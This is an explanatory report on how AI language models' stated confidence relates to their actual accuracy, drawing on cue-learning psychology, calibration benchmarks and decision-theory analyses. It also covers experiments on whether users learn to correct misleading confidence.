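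Showing people average past outcomes largely solves this problem. In 1986, Sniezek and Reeves had 64 undergraduates make 150 predictions from a single cue. On some of the trials, they also showed the average past outcome for the current cue value, which greatly improved the students' predictions. The students didn't need to work out the shape of the relation because the average already reflected it. Their predictions still scattered around the average, so they weren't simply copying it. Sniezek later found that showing people averages and typical ranges made them more consistent and more accurate, while showing them a randomly chosen past case made them less so.

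For an AI's displayed confidence, the equivalent would be the AI's past accuracy at that confidence level. Estimating this accuracy well takes a fairly long record. If the true accuracy is 80 percent, an estimate from 25 answers has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 answers has a standard deviation of 4.

### Seeing the relation itself

A plot can show the whole relation at once, including where it turns. This helped in Hoffman, Earle and Slovic's experiment, where people learned nonlinear relations effectively from a computer display of the task's characteristics and their own responses. People also learned them effectively when they adjusted the cues themselves and heard a tone whose pitch changed with the criterion. They could hear the pitch rise and fall as they moved through a cue's range, much as one sees a curve on a graph.

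Graphics alone don't make people's judgments more accurate. Kerkar's 1984 dissertation, as summarized by Holzworth, compared numerical and graphical displays of the information people used for their judgments. The format changed how much weight people gave the cues but not how accurate their judgments were. A bar showing the current cue value gives people no more information about the relation than a number does.

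Similar displays have also helped medical students. In the 1980s, Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich used a computer program to show students how the weights they appeared to give clinical information compared with the correct weights. These students learned to diagnose urinary tract infections more accurately than students who were told only whether their diagnosis was right. The display showed how important each piece of information was but not the shape of a curve, so the study is weaker evidence about plots of bent relations.

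### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Finding the rule | Applying it steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people the shape | Strong help, even with curves | Some help |
| Labels that suggest the true direction | Help with direction | Some help |
| Extreme cues, for a falling line | Help | No direct evidence |
| Increasing order, for a relation that turns | Slight help | No direct evidence |
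| Plots or displays of the relation | Help | No clear evidence |
| Averages for each cue value | Make discovery unnecessary | Help |
| Leaving out outcomes once people know the rule | No help | Help |
| Practice with a known rule | No help | Reduces random error |

Even a combination of remedies may not make people fully consistent. In 1977, Lindberg and Brehmer gave some students the average and spread of the outcomes for every combination of a linear and a quadratic cue, and let them choose which cases to see. These students used the best possible rules but didn't apply them as consistently as they could have. Once someone knows the rule, it may be safer to write down the best prediction for each cue value and follow the list, although Sniezek and Reeves's students drifted away from a number they could see.

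More trials with the same feedback don't help people much in learning a relation that bends. They can be enough when the relation always rises and the noise is low, as Sawyer found, and some students learned curves from two cues over 640 trials. But someone who is still thinking of a straight line won't get a new rule from seeing another outcome, and someone who already knows the curve may react to the noise in it.

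## What shapes do AI confidence curves take?

The most useful figure for an AI's users would be its past accuracy at each confidence level. Researchers have measured this for many language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Most of the resulting curves rise with confidence but lie below the line of perfect calibration, and a few are nearly flat. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 discussed here include no convincing inverted U.

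### From answers to a curve

A researcher measures a calibration curve using questions with known answers. The model answers each question and gives a confidence score. The researcher marks the answers right or wrong and groups them by confidence, often into ten groups, each 10 percentage points wide. Each group becomes one point on a graph, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its percentage of right answers on the vertical axis.

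Suppose 200 answers have a confidence between 80 and 89 percent, with a mean of 84, and 150 of them (75 percent) are right. They are plotted as one point, with 84 on the confidence axis and 75 on the accuracy axis. This is 9 percentage points below the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains.

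Wide confidence groups can hide a bend in the curve, but narrow ones contain few answers, so their accuracy is uncertain. The choice of width matters most at the top, where a single group from 90 to 100 percent may contain most of the answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts answers at exactly 100 percent in a separate group.

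Researchers often reduce the whole curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and mean confidence.

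Very different curves can have the same ECE. Suppose an AI gives equally many answers at five confidence levels and is always 6 points too confident:

| Displayed confidence | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 84 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Another AI is perfectly calibrated up to 70 percent, but its accuracy doesn't rise any further:

| Displayed confidence | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
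|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The ECE is 6 points for both AIs, but it also depends on how often they use each confidence level. If both gave 80 percent of their answers at 90 percent confidence and 5 percent at each of the other levels, the ECE would stay at 6 points for the first and rise to 16.5 for the second, although neither curve had changed.

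An AI can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are uninformative. If it shows 80 percent beside every answer and is right 80 percent of the time, its ECE is zero, but the score doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a forum post, reports a similar case. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE of the models tested because its confidence and accuracy were both flat and happened to match.

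### Stated and computed confidence

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can use the probability of the model's answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, as its confidence. In a variant called P(True), described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of the token "true". They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "very high". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated and computed confidence aren't interchangeable, and notes that users rely on what the model states and how it behaves.

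The early results concerned computed probabilities. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report found that the model was well calibrated before the training that turned it into a chat assistant and less so afterward. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes this decline as a general finding but questions whether these probabilities should count as confidence. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right about its best answer gets the highest score by always giving that answer, and so assigning it a probability of 100 percent.

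Newer comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated and that token probabilities tended to be higher. But these models wrote out their reasoning first, and once the reasoning has named an answer, the matching token is almost certain to follow. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the opposite for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that was right only 16 percent of the time. The model's ECE was 50 points for token probabilities and 78 for stated confidence. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, its stated confidence must have averaged about 94 percent.

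Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers compare the kinds of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method of comparison can change which kind looks better, even when the answers are the same. The rest of the measurements here concern stated confidence, since that is what a chatbot's user is likely to see.

### How often do models state 90 percent or more?

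*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one leading model from each of six companies. Each model answered 41 questions about a collection of synthetic financial documents three times, giving a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. In the easier version, the models received only the documents that contained the answer. In the harder version, they had to find those documents among many irrelevant ones.

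Across the six models, stated confidence was 90 or more for 89 percent of answers in the easier version and 78 percent in the harder version. It was at least 90 for all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the easier version. The table covers the harder version and leaves out answers without a numerical confidence.

| Model | Share of answers at 90–100 | Mean confidence of these | Accuracy of these | Shortfall in points |
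|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 96% | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 90% | 99% | 80% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 70% | 93% | 92% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 69% | 94% | 89% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 62% | 94% | 93% | 1 |

The three models whose confidence scores bunched most were also the most overconfident at the top of the scale. The exact shortfalls are less certain, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong when they had an unexpected format. Accepting more formats changed the grades of 46 answers, about 3 percent of the total, from wrong to right. The three runs of each question are also not independent, so the results rest on fewer independent cases than there are answers.

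Stated confidence also tends to come in round numbers. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91 percent of the confidence scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61 percent from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found a more extreme case in long scientific answers, where models used only a few scores, most of them high.

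Confidence scores don't always bunch at the top. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Most of these models used low numbers when the task was hard enough, perhaps because picking one person out of so many is obviously difficult. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 11 percent of the time and stated 14 percent on average, while Gemini 4 Argon was right 15 percent of the time and stated 22 percent. The newest Claude models understated their accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5 percent of the time but stated 43 percent.

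### Does accuracy level off or fall at the top?

Top-end overconfidence means that accuracy falls furthest short of displayed confidence at the highest levels. Sánchez's results don't follow this pattern. Combining the six models' answers in the harder version gives a curve that rises all the way:

| Stated confidence | Below 60 | 60–79 | 80–89 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 25 | 39 | 95 | 564 |
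| Mean confidence | 36% | 71% | 85% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 4% | 41% | 64% | 85% |

Accuracy falls short of confidence by about 30 points at the lower confidence levels and 11 at the top. Mixing models doesn't fully explain this narrowing, because Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were each 20 to 26 points overconfident between 80 and 89 percent, but 5 points or less above that. Muse Spark 1.2's accuracy leveled off instead, at 80 percent for answers with confidence in the 80s and 78 percent for those in the 90s. Just over half of all wrong answers with a numerical confidence were still in the top group, because most answers were there.

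Forecasts come closer to showing overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All the events were decided after the models' training data ended. The table shows accuracy, calculated from Nel's error rates. Each column includes the answers counted in the columns to its right.

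| Model | Accuracy above 70% confidence | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | 74% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 67% | 68% |

All five models should have been right more than 90 percent of the time in the last column, where their confidence was above 90. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B were barely more accurate there than when their confidence was above 70, so their accuracy fell further short of their confidence. Kimi K2's accuracy even fell slightly, though with so few questions this could easily be chance.

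Another of Nel's tables seems to show accuracy falling much more steeply as confidence rises. In that table, GPT-5.2 is right 49 percent of the time at confidence levels in the 70s, 39 percent in the 80s and 34 percent in the 90s. This is hard to reconcile with the error rates, which imply that GPT-5.2 was right 72 percent of the time when its confidence was above 90.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up about what the percentage meant. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It gave a figure below 50 only once, although it must often have answered "no" to be right 65 percent of the time when only 40 percent of the events happened. The accuracies in the table average 40 percent across all of GPT-5.2's answers, which matches the share of events that happened rather than the model's 65 percent accuracy.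 The curve therefore seems to fall because many of GPT-5.2's most confident answers were "no", not because they were wrong.

The same problem probably inflates GPT-5.2's published ECE of 39.5 points. Its average confidence was 80 percent and its accuracy was 65 percent, a difference of only 15 points.

### Harder questions and newer models

The same model can be underconfident on one test and badly overconfident on another. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy averaged 79 percent, but the gap depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 92 percent on science trivia, and it got 97 percent of the questions right. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, its stated confidence averaged 86 percent, but it got only 36 percent right. On an equal mix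 of the two, it would be right about two thirds of the time, with an average confidence close to 90 percent.

Trivia and logic differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty varied. The models guessed how long an American of a given sex and minimum age would live, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Government life tables supplied the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34 percent on average when the true figure was 10 percent. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81 percent when the true figure was 92 percent. Stated confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little. This "hard-easy effect" also occurs in people.

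School exams can produce good curves for the same reason. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that on Brazilian university entrance exams, models were over 90 percent accurate on the answers they were most confident about, and their accuracy fell steadily as their stated uncertainty rose.

Unsolved mathematics is at the other extreme. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving, and then try to solve them. Their main analysis covers 87 problems.

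| Stated chance of success | 50–59% | 60–69% | 70–79% | 80–89% | 90–99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 42 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Solved | 5% | 5% | 18% | 38% | 0% |

The model gave itself an average 62 percent chance of solving a problem and solved 10 percent. But in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. The zero at the end of the curve comes from a single failed problem, so it is no evidence that the curve turns down. The figure before it is also very uncertain, since three successes in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 69 percent.

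The shape can also change when a company replaces a model, and calibration can get worse. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, models judged supplied answers, about half of which were false. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average confidence in the answers was 60 percent, while that of its successor, Sonnet 4, was 96 percent. The ECE rose from 8 to 45 points on this test but fell from 39 to 33 on the logic puzzles.

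ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. The ECE of Claude Opus went from 12 points in version 4.1 to 14 in version 4.5 and 7 in version 4.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 19 points, and the later but smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 34. At OpenAI, the change had been for the better in April 2025, when Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, found much lower calibration errors for the two new models than for their predecessors on a very hard exam.

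### Which shapes occur?

The positive linear shape, one of the five from the cue-learning experiments, fits some of the best-calibrated models. Claude Opus 4.6's curve followed the diagonal closely in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Other curves rise but bend. The curve in Khaitan and colleagues' results is nearly flat at first and then steepens, though the steep part is based on few problems. GPT-5.2's curve in Nel's forecasts flattens at the top.

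A few curves resemble a threshold. In the easier version of Sánchez's test, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy was about 40 percent at confidences from 60 to 79 (2 of 5 answers) and from 80 to 89 (5 of 13), then jumped to about 95 percent from 90 upward (100 of 105). In the harder version, its accuracy rose more gradually, even though the questions were the same.

Some curves are close to flat, a shape that the cue-learning experiments rarely used because it leaves nothing to learn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a nearly flat curve in ConfidenceBench, with most of its answers either near 25 percent confidence or above 80. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found no correlation between stated scores and accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. Confidence expressed in words can be just as uninformative. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*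 (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak or strong. The larger model's strongly worded answers were wrong 39 percent of the time and the smaller model's 49 percent, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o.

| Shape | Example | How common in these measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Positive linear, roughly | Claude Opus 4.6, multiple choice | Some well-calibrated models |
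| Rising but curved | GPT-5.2, forecasts | Common, often with too few answers to be sure of the bend |
| Threshold | Qwen3.8-Max, document questions | A few possible cases |
| Flat | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, multiple choice | Several cases |
| Negative linear | None | Not found |
| Inverted-U | None convincing | Not found |

These labels are only a rough guide to how often each shape occurs among the AIs people use. Researchers choose which models and questions to test, and many publish only an ECE, which doesn't reveal the shape.

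A fall in accuracy within the top confidence group could also go unnoticed. If an AI was right on 90 percent of its answers at 92 percent confidence but only 80 percent at 99 percent confidence, a group covering 90 to 100 would combine both results into a single point. To find such an inverted U, researchers would have to split that range into smaller groups and collect enough answers in each.

A person who uses several AIs could find that accuracy falls as confidence rises, even if each AI's own accuracy rises with its confidence. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, the top-group answers of Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had an average confidence of 93 or 94 percent, and 91 percent of them were right. The top-group answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 had an average confidence of 97 to 99 percent, but only 80 percent were right. For someone who read all six models'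 scores on the same scale, an answer with confidence near 98 percent could therefore be less likely to be right than one near 94 percent.

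## When does a bent confidence curve lead users to wrong decisions?

A user choosing between an AI's answer and their own only needs to know, at each confidence level, whether the AI is right more often than they are. They can misjudge the AI's accuracy by a lot and still choose correctly. If accuracy only rises with confidence, they can accept the AI's answers above a single cutoff, however bent the curve is, but a single cutoff may not work if accuracy falls at the highest confidence levels.

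### Why one cutoff is enough for a rising curve

Suppose a user is right 75 percent of the time, whatever confidence the AI displays. The user should accept the AI's answer wherever its accuracy is above 75 percent. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, it stays above 75 percent once it passes that mark, so the confidence levels worth accepting all lie above those worth rejecting. This holds whether the curve is straight, jumps or flattens out. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses "switch-point" for the confidence at which the AI becomes as accurate as the user.

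The same condition applies to medical tests. According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), a cutoff on a score makes sense if the probability of the event never falls as the score rises. Hemoglobin in pregnancy doesn't meet this condition, because both low and high levels can cause low birth weight. Doctors therefore need a normal range with a lower and an upper limit, as *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range* explains.

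Users may also accept an answer to save effort. In the model in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the problem oneself costs $\lambda$. From these payoffs, it follows that the user should accept when

$$a > u - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy at the displayed confidence and $u$ is the user's own accuracy. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, a user who is right 75 percent of the time should accept any answer with more than a 62.5 percent chance of being right. Effort lowers the bar the AI has to clear, but one cutoff is still enough if the curve only rises.

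### A curve that turns down at the top

In this invented example, the AI's accuracy rises with its confidence up to 90 percent and then drops.

| Displayed confidence | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55 | 68 | 80 | 82 | 65 |
| Share of cases | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

The user alone is right 75 percent of the time and effort costs nothing, so the AI's answer is worth accepting only at 80 and 90. The user then gets 0.25 × 80 + 0.30 × 82 + 0.45 × 75 = 78.35 percent of the cases right. No cutoff does as well:

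| Levels at which the user accepts | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 75.00% |
| 100 | 73.00% |
| 90 and 100 | 75.10% |
| 80, 90 and 100 | 76.35% |
| 70 to 100 | 75.30% |
| All | 73.30% |
| 80 and 90 only | 78.35% |

A user who takes the displayed confidence at face value accepts at 80, 90 and 100, because all three are above 75. This gives 76.35 percent, which is 1.35 points better than working alone. The possible gain was 3.35 points, so the user misses about 60 percent of it. Taking the numbers at face value is still a natural choice. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out that the best rule depends on the true accuracy behind each forecast, which decision-makers usually don't know, so they use the forecast itself.

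Requiring more confidence before accepting an answer makes the result worse here, though a user who has noticed that the AI is overconfident might try it. Raising the cutoff from 80 to 90 lowers the result to 75.10 percent, and raising the cutoff to 100 lowers it to 73 percent, because each step discards good answers and keeps the bad ones.

Learning a straight line from experience doesn't help either. The best-fitting line, weighted by how often each confidence level occurs, rises by about 2.5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of confidence. It predicts an accuracy of just under 75 percent at a confidence of 90 and 77 percent at 100, where the actual accuracy is 65 percent. A user who followed the line exactly would accept only at a confidence of 100 and do two points worse than with no AI.

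Fitting a curve that never falls can cause the same problem as fitting a straight line. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* describes a standard method for fitting such a curve, which merges neighboring levels whenever the higher one has the lower accuracy. In this example, the method leaves the two lowest levels at 55 and 68 percent and merges the other three into a single accuracy of 76.8 percent. The user would accept at all three and again get 76.35 percent. Even with unlimited data, a user who allows any bend except a fall therefore loses the same 2 points.

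### Overconfidence that costs nothing

Now suppose that when the AI displays 100 percent confidence, its accuracy stays at 82 percent instead of falling to 65. It is still 18 points overconfident there, but a user who is right 75 percent of the time alone can take every number at face value and make the best choice at every confidence level. That user ends up being right 79.75 percent of the time.

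The same curve does mislead a more accurate user. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time should never accept this AI's answers. If they take its confidence at face value, they will accept answers with confidence of 90 or 100 and get 83.5 percent right, a loss of 1.5 points. A user who knows about the problem can avoid the whole loss by setting the cutoff above 100.

In general, an overconfident score misleads a user only if the user's accuracy lies between the AI's true accuracy and the displayed score. The resulting loss in accuracy is the share of cases with that score times the gap between the user's accuracy and the AI's. The table gives the total loss, in percentage points, from taking confidence scores at face value.

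| User's own accuracy | 62% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the top falls to 65% | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy at the top stays at 82% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Even the fall in accuracy at high confidence doesn't hurt the weakest user, who is right less often than the AI is at its worst high-confidence level. Nor would it hurt the user with the 62.5 percent bar in the effort example. Skilled users are most at risk because they have good answers of their own to give up. In Nel's forecasts, for example, GPT-5.2 was right about 72 percent of the time when its confidence was above 90. Accepting those answers would help someone who gets 65 percent of such questions right and hurt someone who gets 80 percent right.

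Hu and Wu (2024) give an example with weather forecasts in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Half of the forecasts put the chance of rain at 40 percent when the true chance is 20, and the other half put it at 60 percent when the true chance is 80. The expected calibration error is 20 points. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50 percent makes the same choices as they would if they knew the true chances, because each forecast is on the same side of 50 percent as the true chance.

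The same forecasts could cause losses in a decision with a different threshold, so Hu and Wu measure the largest loss that miscalibration could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that this loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. A small calibration error therefore guarantees a small loss in any such decision, but users may lose nothing in a particular decision even when the error is large.

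Someone who suspects miscalibration but doesn't know its direction has a harder problem. In an example from *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 5 percent. Lowering the threshold to 3 percent would protect patients if the predictions are too low, but cause needless treatment if they are too high.

### How much evidence it takes to find a fall

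People could miss the fall in accuracy at the highest confidence scores because they expect a rising line and never consider another shape. They could also miss it because they haven't seen enough cases, which would limit even a perfectly rational learner.

Users can get some of the evidence quickly, because a single wrong answer at a displayed confidence of 100 percent proves that 100 doesn't mean certainty. If the true accuracy at that level is 65 percent, the first error takes about three cases on average, and ten cases will include at least one error about 99 percent of the time. A single error can't disprove any other level, since an AI that shows 90 percent should be wrong about 10 percent of the time.

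But that error doesn't tell the user whether to stop accepting. It would also turn up, only a little later, if accuracy at the top were 82 percent, and in that case the user with 75 percent accuracy should carry on accepting. To discover the fall, the user has to compare two error rates. The usual formula for the number of cases needed at each level is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

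where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The constants are for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With accuracies of 65 and 82 percent, $n$ is about 105. If the AI used its five confidence levels equally often, the user would need about 525 decisions to collect that many cases at each. With the shares in the example, about 430 decisions would give the same chance of detecting the fall, because having about 129 cases at 90 would make up for having only 86 at 100.

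The user's decision depends on whether accuracy at 100 is below their own 75 percent, rather than on how it compares with accuracy at the level below. The gap from the user's accuracy is only 10 points, so detecting it by the same standard takes about 157 cases at the top level, or 785 decisions in all, even if the user knows their own accuracy exactly.

Users have no reason to wait for evidence that meets these scientific standards. Someone who acts on the record so far will do better than chance much earlier. After 20 cases at the top level, which take about 100 decisions to collect, the AI's observed accuracy will be below 75 percent about three times in four. The rest of the time, the user would keep accepting the AI's advice. Waiting also adds few errors, since taking confidence at face value leads to 2 extra errors per 100 decisions, or about 9 over the 430 decisions it takes to detect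 the fall reliably.

These counts assume that the user learns in every case whether the AI was right and keeps an accurate tally by confidence level. A user who accepts answers without checking them gets no evidence, and one who relies on memory gets less than the formula assumes. More cases wouldn't help a user who keeps fitting a straight line to them.

### When the user's accuracy varies too

So far we have assumed that the user is equally accurate at every level of AI confidence, but questions that are easy for the AI are often easy for the user too. The better choice then depends on the difference between their accuracies, which can switch between rising and falling as the AI's confidence increases, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated AI shows confidence of 70, 80 and 90 percent, and the user is right 75, 75 and 95 percent of the time on the same questions. The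 AI is the better choice only at 80 percent, so a single cutoff on its confidence would fail even though its calibration curve is a straight line.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study a related problem in which a person has to make a yes-or-no decision. The person has some confidence that "yes" is right, and the AI then displays its own probability that "yes" is right. The researchers assume that a rational person never switches from yes to no because either confidence went up, and they call this kind of policy monotone.

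Their first theorem is that every monotone policy can be worse than the best possible policy, even if the AI is calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. The proof uses an example with three confidence levels for the person and three for the AI. The table below shows a version with illustrative numbers. Each cell gives the true chance that "yes" is right, and the six combinations that occur are equally common.

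| Person's own confidence | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | never occurs | never occurs |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | never occurs |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each column averages to the number the AI shows, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The chance of "yes" also rises with the person's own confidence, from 20 to 50 to 60 percent. But a person with high confidence should say yes when the AI shows 40 percent and no when it shows 50. The best policy is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best monotone policy. The example is artificial, but one such reversal is enough for the theorem. Reversals can arise because the person knows things the AI doesn't, so a number that is correct on average can be wrong when the person feels sure.

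Their second theorem shows that this can't happen when the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's, meaning that the chance of "yes" never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. Some monotone policy is then optimal. If the chance falls, but by no more than $\alpha$, some monotone policy is still close to optimal. With a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, their formula limits the loss to 2.5 times $\alpha$, so falls of up to 2 percentage points would lower the chance of a right decision by at most 5 percentage points.

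Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked these ideas against existing data from 471 Americans, who judged paintings, sarcasm, people's incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's advice. In all four tasks, people moved their confidence up or down in step with the AI's, as the researchers had assumed. The cities task was the best aligned, and it was the only one in which people with advice outperformed the AI alone.

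That pattern fits the theory, but four tasks that differ in many ways can't establish it, and the researchers urge caution. The size of the shortfall also doesn't match the degree of misalignment. On incomes, by far the worst-aligned task, people with advice ranked cases almost as well as the AI (79.9 against 80.0 percent of pairs in the right order). On paintings, where alignment was much better, they ranked 82.0 percent of pairs correctly, against 86.7 for the AI. One reason may be that people were already nearly as good as the AI at judging incomes, which left little room for a shortfall.

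### Changing the alignment in an experiment

The same researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), in which about 400 people played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The AI then showed its probability of red, and the participant could change the guess before seeing the card.

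The AI was calibrated in three of the four groups, and the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, those cards understated the share of red cards in piles that were redder than the AI's figure and overstated it in piles that were less red. Participants in the two better-aligned groups corrected a first guess of the less likely color at least 15 percentage points more often, but they kept a first guess of the more likely color 1 or 2 points less often.

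These groups differed in both alignment and the cards they saw, so the fourth group is a better test of alignment. Its members saw the same kind of misleading samples as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had corrected the AI's probabilities separately for each level of the participants' own confidence. They based the correction on games played by 302 other people. It improved final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence for an improvement after a poor first guess was weak.

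The experiment also gives reason to doubt that monotone policies were the main obstacle, because in every group the best monotone policy would have been almost as accurate as the best policy of any kind. The large differences between groups must therefore come mostly from how people combined the AI's number with what they had seen, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Alignment may matter more for how fast a learner can find a good policy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment, the best policy has one cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's own confidence. With four levels of user confidence and ten of AI confidence, a learner has to find four cutoffs instead of the best decision for each of 40 combinations.

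In tests on recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that looked for cutoffs lost less while learning than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the chance of "yes" didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

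## Do people learn to correct an AI's misleading confidence?

People can learn within a few dozen trials to correct some kinds of misleading confidence if they find out after every answer whether the AI was right. The most direct test is *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), in which 200 people predicted from an AI's displayed confidence whether its answer was correct. The study did not test overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale. In experiments with less feedback, people corrected much less or not at all.

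### Fifty trials with a misleading AI

In each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer to which color had more dots, along with its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether their judgment was right. Both colors always had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

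The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In the standard group, its confidence centered on 73 percent when it was right and 27 percent when it was wrong. These figures were 88 and 50 percent in the overconfidence group, and 50 and 12 percent in the underconfidence group. In the reversed group, the AI was less confident when it was right (27 percent) than when it was wrong (73 percent). The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

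| AI's confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Part of the 32-point gain in the overconfidence group came from learning to use the AI's confidence score at all, rather than from learning to correct it. The standard group also gained 24 points, even though its members could have scored about 97 percent from the start by accepting every answer shown with confidence above 50 percent and rejecting every answer below it.

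But the overconfidence group did learn to correct the scores. The same simple rule, with a guess at exactly 50 percent, would have produced a score of only 75 percent in this group, because following it means accepting half of the AI's wrong answers. Participants accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers in the first ten trials and only 19 percent in the last ten, while still accepting 92 percent of the right ones. They must have started requiring higher confidence before accepting an answer.

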